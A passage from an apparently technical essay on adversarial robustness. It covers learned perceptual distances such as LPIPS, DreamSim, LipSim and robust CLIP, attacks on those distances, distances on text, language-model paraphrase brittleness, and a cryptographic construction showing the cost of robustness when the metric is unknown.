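Choices of this kind can show which of two pictures is closer to the reference, and so put distances in order, but they don't show whether a person would notice any difference from the reference. A definition of robustness that uses a learned distance needs a threshold, so researchers also have to ask people whether they notice a difference.

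### Training against perceptual balls

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed people a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then either an altered version or the same photograph for one second, and asked whether the two images were the same. People called 4.1% of the identical pairs different. The study collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each.

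The average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated strongly with how often people noticed it (r = 0.94). The version of LPIPS used has no fitted weights and already includes the square root. The correlation is between averages over many pictures, so it is weaker evidence about whether a given LPIPS distance is visible on a single picture.

They then trained networks against the worst change they could find within an LPIPS ball. They searched for it by increasing the network's error while penalising any distance beyond the ball's radius. They tested the networks on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, using five attacks not used in training: ℓ2 changes, ℓ∞ changes, small warps, recolouring and changes to the JPEG compression. A picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks.

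| Training on ImageNet-100 | Unaltered pictures | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 81.7% | 0.5% |
| Against ℓ2 changes | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Against LPIPS changes | 72.6% | 32.5% |

The broader protection lowers accuracy against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for ℓ∞ kept 49.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while those trained with LPIPS kept about 30%. But the best LPIPS-trained network for each of the other attacks did better than networks trained against that attack alone, keeping 64.5% rather than 53.9% under warps and 71.0% rather than 65.0% under recolouring. Laidlaw and colleagues have found a training target that covers many kinds of change, but their networks are still far from robust to the changes it covers. Under the strongest attack within the LPIPS ball, the best ImageNet-100 network kept only 2.4% accuracy.

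### Fooling the distance itself

A learned distance is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can look for small pixel changes that alter it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports imperceptible changes that reverse a metric's choice of which of two pictures is closer to a reference picture, while people's choice stays the same. In *LipSim* (2023), Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues measured how vulnerable DreamSim is to such changes by altering only the reference picture.

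| ℓ2 size of the attack | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 72.2% |

An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by a third of a grey level. In another test, an attack of size 1 typically moved a photograph a DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from the original, which is as large as the distance between pictures of different things. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite earlier work that found LPIPS vulnerable to a one-pixel shift, even without an attacker.

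Such a distance poses no topological problem. Wherever the features are not all zero, they change continuously with the pixels, so an open set of the learned distance is also open under ℓ2. This gives the coarser topology that Hornischer suggests. But continuity does not limit how quickly the features change with the pixels.

LipSim adds that limit. Its network f has Lipschitz constant 1 in ℓ2 and is trained to imitate DreamSim's features, which it rescales to length 1. Suppose y₀ and y₁ are the two candidates and the reference x is closer to y₁ by a margin M, measured by 1 − cos θ. Moving the reference by δ changes the margin by

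⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(y₁) − f(y₀)⟩,

which is at most ‖δ‖ · ‖f(y₁) − f(y₀)‖. The choice therefore cannot change while ‖δ‖ is below M / ‖f(y₁) − f(y₀)‖. With a margin of 0.15 and candidate features 0.5 apart, for example, the guaranteed radius is 0.3.

LipSim's provable guarantees are modest. The version with the highest guarantees at large radii agrees with people on 81.3% of unaltered cases. It provably keeps the right choice on 64.8% of cases for alterations of size up to 36/255, and on 25.4% for alterations up to 108/255, or 0.42. Attacks of size 0.5 did much less damage than these guarantees allow for, so either the bounds are loose or the attacks failed to find the most damaging alterations.

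Another option is to train against attacks and give up the proof. *R-LPIPS* (2023) did this for LPIPS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) did it for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. The training keeps the features of an attacked picture close to the original network's features for the unattacked one. With θ as the angle between two pictures' features, the distance is √(1 − cos θ), which is a pseudometric.

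Robust training raised one version of CLIP's agreement with people on NIGHTS from 85.1% to 91.1%, although it used no human judgements of similarity. Under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, agreement rose from 0.0% to 71.8%. Both scores improved, whereas robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. A plausible reason is that the features learned in ordinary training include many that people ignore, and these distort the distance even without an attack. On LPIPS's own collection of distorted patches, the gain was smaller, from 69.1% to 74.1%, and attacks still reduced agreement to 20.3%.

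### Alike in what respect?

All these distances give one number per pair of pictures. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, object that people's answers depend on which aspect of the pictures they compare. For example, two pictures of cow statues can match in colour but differ in pose. The researchers collected about a million judgements on 24,342 sets of three pictures, each time asking which picture was the odd one out in a named respect, such as lighting or background. Even the strongest general vision-language models often disagreed with the human consensus, and a model fine-tuned on the judgements came considerably closer.

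This fits the idea of a separate oracle distance for each task, because the respect named in the text determines which differences count. One version of the model encodes each picture separately, given the text. For any fixed text, this defines a feature map, and the ℓ2 distance between the rescaled features is a pseudometric. The most accurate version processes both pictures together. Its distance is symmetric by construction, but the features of one picture can depend on the other, so the triangle inequality is not guaranteed.

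Other recent work fits distances to still narrower kinds of human judgement. *AlignFace* (2026) fits a distance to judgements about faces and finds that it matches people's judgements significantly better than general-purpose distances do. *CLPIPS* (2026) adjusts LPIPS to people's rankings of generated images, arguing that existing distances still miss what a particular user or task requires.

### Distances on text

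Edit distance counts the characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is a metric, but it is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Turning "The drug is safe" into "The drug is not safe" takes four insertions, counting the space. Turning the original sentence into "The medicine is safe", which means almost the same thing, takes seven edits. A classifier that is robust to four edits must give the first two sentences the same label, which is the same problem as with the edited 3. Tramèr and colleagues mention a study by Kaushik and colleagues in which people made the smallest edits that would change a document's meaning.

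Synonym sets avoid this problem by allowing each word to be replaced only with substitutes from a list, which rules out inserting "not". A ten-word sentence with five options for each word has 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, versions to check. The lists also depend on context. "Hard" can replace "difficult" in one sentence and "firm" in another, but a firm exam is not a difficult one. If synonyms were at distance zero, the triangle inequality would put "difficult" and "firm" at distance zero as well. Counting replacements avoids this but treats every replacement as equally large.

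A third option is to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the lists. A simple embedding averages one vector of length 1 for each word. Adding "not" to a sentence of n words moves the average by at most 2/(n + 1), which is less than 0.1 for a sentence of 20 words. This embedding also ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are at distance zero. Modern embeddings take order and context into account, and the bound does not apply to them. Their training determines whether they separate a sentence from its negation.

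An ideal pseudometric for text would be zero exactly when two texts have the same meaning. It would group texts into classes of paraphrases, and deciding whether two texts belong to the same class requires understanding both. In practice, researchers write or generate a few paraphrases and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

Language models often fail to answer consistently when questions are reworded. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reworded multiple-choice science questions for two models with about seven billion parameters each. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, from starting levels between 75% and 90%. Some answers went from wrong to right, so more answers changed than the net fall shows. Rewordings that made questions less clear would also lower accuracy, and both models are small by current standards.

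*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separates two scores, one for questions that a model gets right in at least one wording and one for questions that it gets right in every wording. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right on each of five wordings would get at least one right 99.97% of the time, but all five only 33% of the time. The stricter score is the counterpart of accuracy under attack. A gap between the scores may disadvantage people who write in a second language or a dialect, because they have less control over which wording the model receives.

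There seems to be no simple way to word a prompt so that it gives stable results. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) applied 26 types of paraphrase to the prompts of 120 tasks and found that the right type of change could improve the performance of five chat models. But *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers and tested six features of the prompt, including length, syntax and the role assigned to the model. None of these features consistently raised the agreement between graders.

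Some rewordings should change the answer in a predictable way. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) also compares asking a model which of two things is larger with asking which is smaller. A pseudometric that put these two questions at distance zero would wrongly require the model to give the same answer to both.

### When nobody knows the metric in advance

If people cannot settle on a distance, one could train a classifier to be robust under all the plausible ones, but it may have to be far larger than a classifier robust under any single one. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a problem where this is the case.

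Their metrics are weighted versions of ℓ0. Changing feature i of an input with n features adds wᵢ to the distance, which the attacker has to keep below 1. Protected features have weight 1, so the attacker cannot change them, and all others have weight 1/n.

For example, when n = 3 and two features are protected, an input of class b (0 or 1) consists of three encryptions of b, each made with a different key. The keys are so large that storing even one takes up much of a classifier's memory.

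- A classifier with all three keys decrypts everything and takes the majority. The attacker can change only one feature, so the majority is always right under any of the metrics.
- A classifier with room for one key is also robust if the metric is known before training, because it can store the key to a protected feature.
- If the attacker picks the metric after training, the classifier with one key fails. The attacker chooses a metric that leaves the corresponding feature unprotected and replaces that feature with an encryption of the wrong label, at a cost of 1/3.

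The full result uses many features. If storing one key takes ℓ bits, a classifier of roughly that size is enough under a known metric, and one of size n · ℓ is enough under every metric in the family. Below about half of n · ℓ, an efficient attacker can defeat any efficient classifier. The paper's example has n = 10,000 and ℓ = 10¹⁰. A known metric then requires about 1.25 gigabytes. For an attacker who has to alter at most a quarter of the features, the formula gives a lower limit of 2.5 × 10¹³ bits, or about 3 terabytes, for an unknown one. (The paper prints 2.5 × 10¹², which does not match its own formula.)

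The attacker can find out which features the classifier uses without seeing inside it. The attacker replaces one feature at a time with an encryption of the wrong label and checks on many inputs whether the classifier's accuracy changes. If the accuracy changes, the classifier must contain the key to that feature. The encryption is of a special kind that no one can decrypt better than chance with only part of a key, so a small classifier can depend on only a few features.

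The theorem assumes that the classifier's size is limited, since otherwise it could store all the training data and learn afresh once the metric was known. It also assumes that the encryption is secure, which rests on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and that the attacker can query the classifier and choose the metric after seeing how it responds. Real photographs do not consist of encrypted labels, so the theorem shows that such problems exist but not that image recognition is one of them. The failure of ℓ∞-trained networks against warps and recolouring is more direct evidence that a wrong guess about the metric leaves classifiers vulnerable in practice.

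All the metrics in this construction have the same open sets. As with ordinary ℓ0, every set is open, so every classifier is continuous under all of them. The small classifier lacks information about which changes count as small, and that depends entirely on the sizes of the distances.
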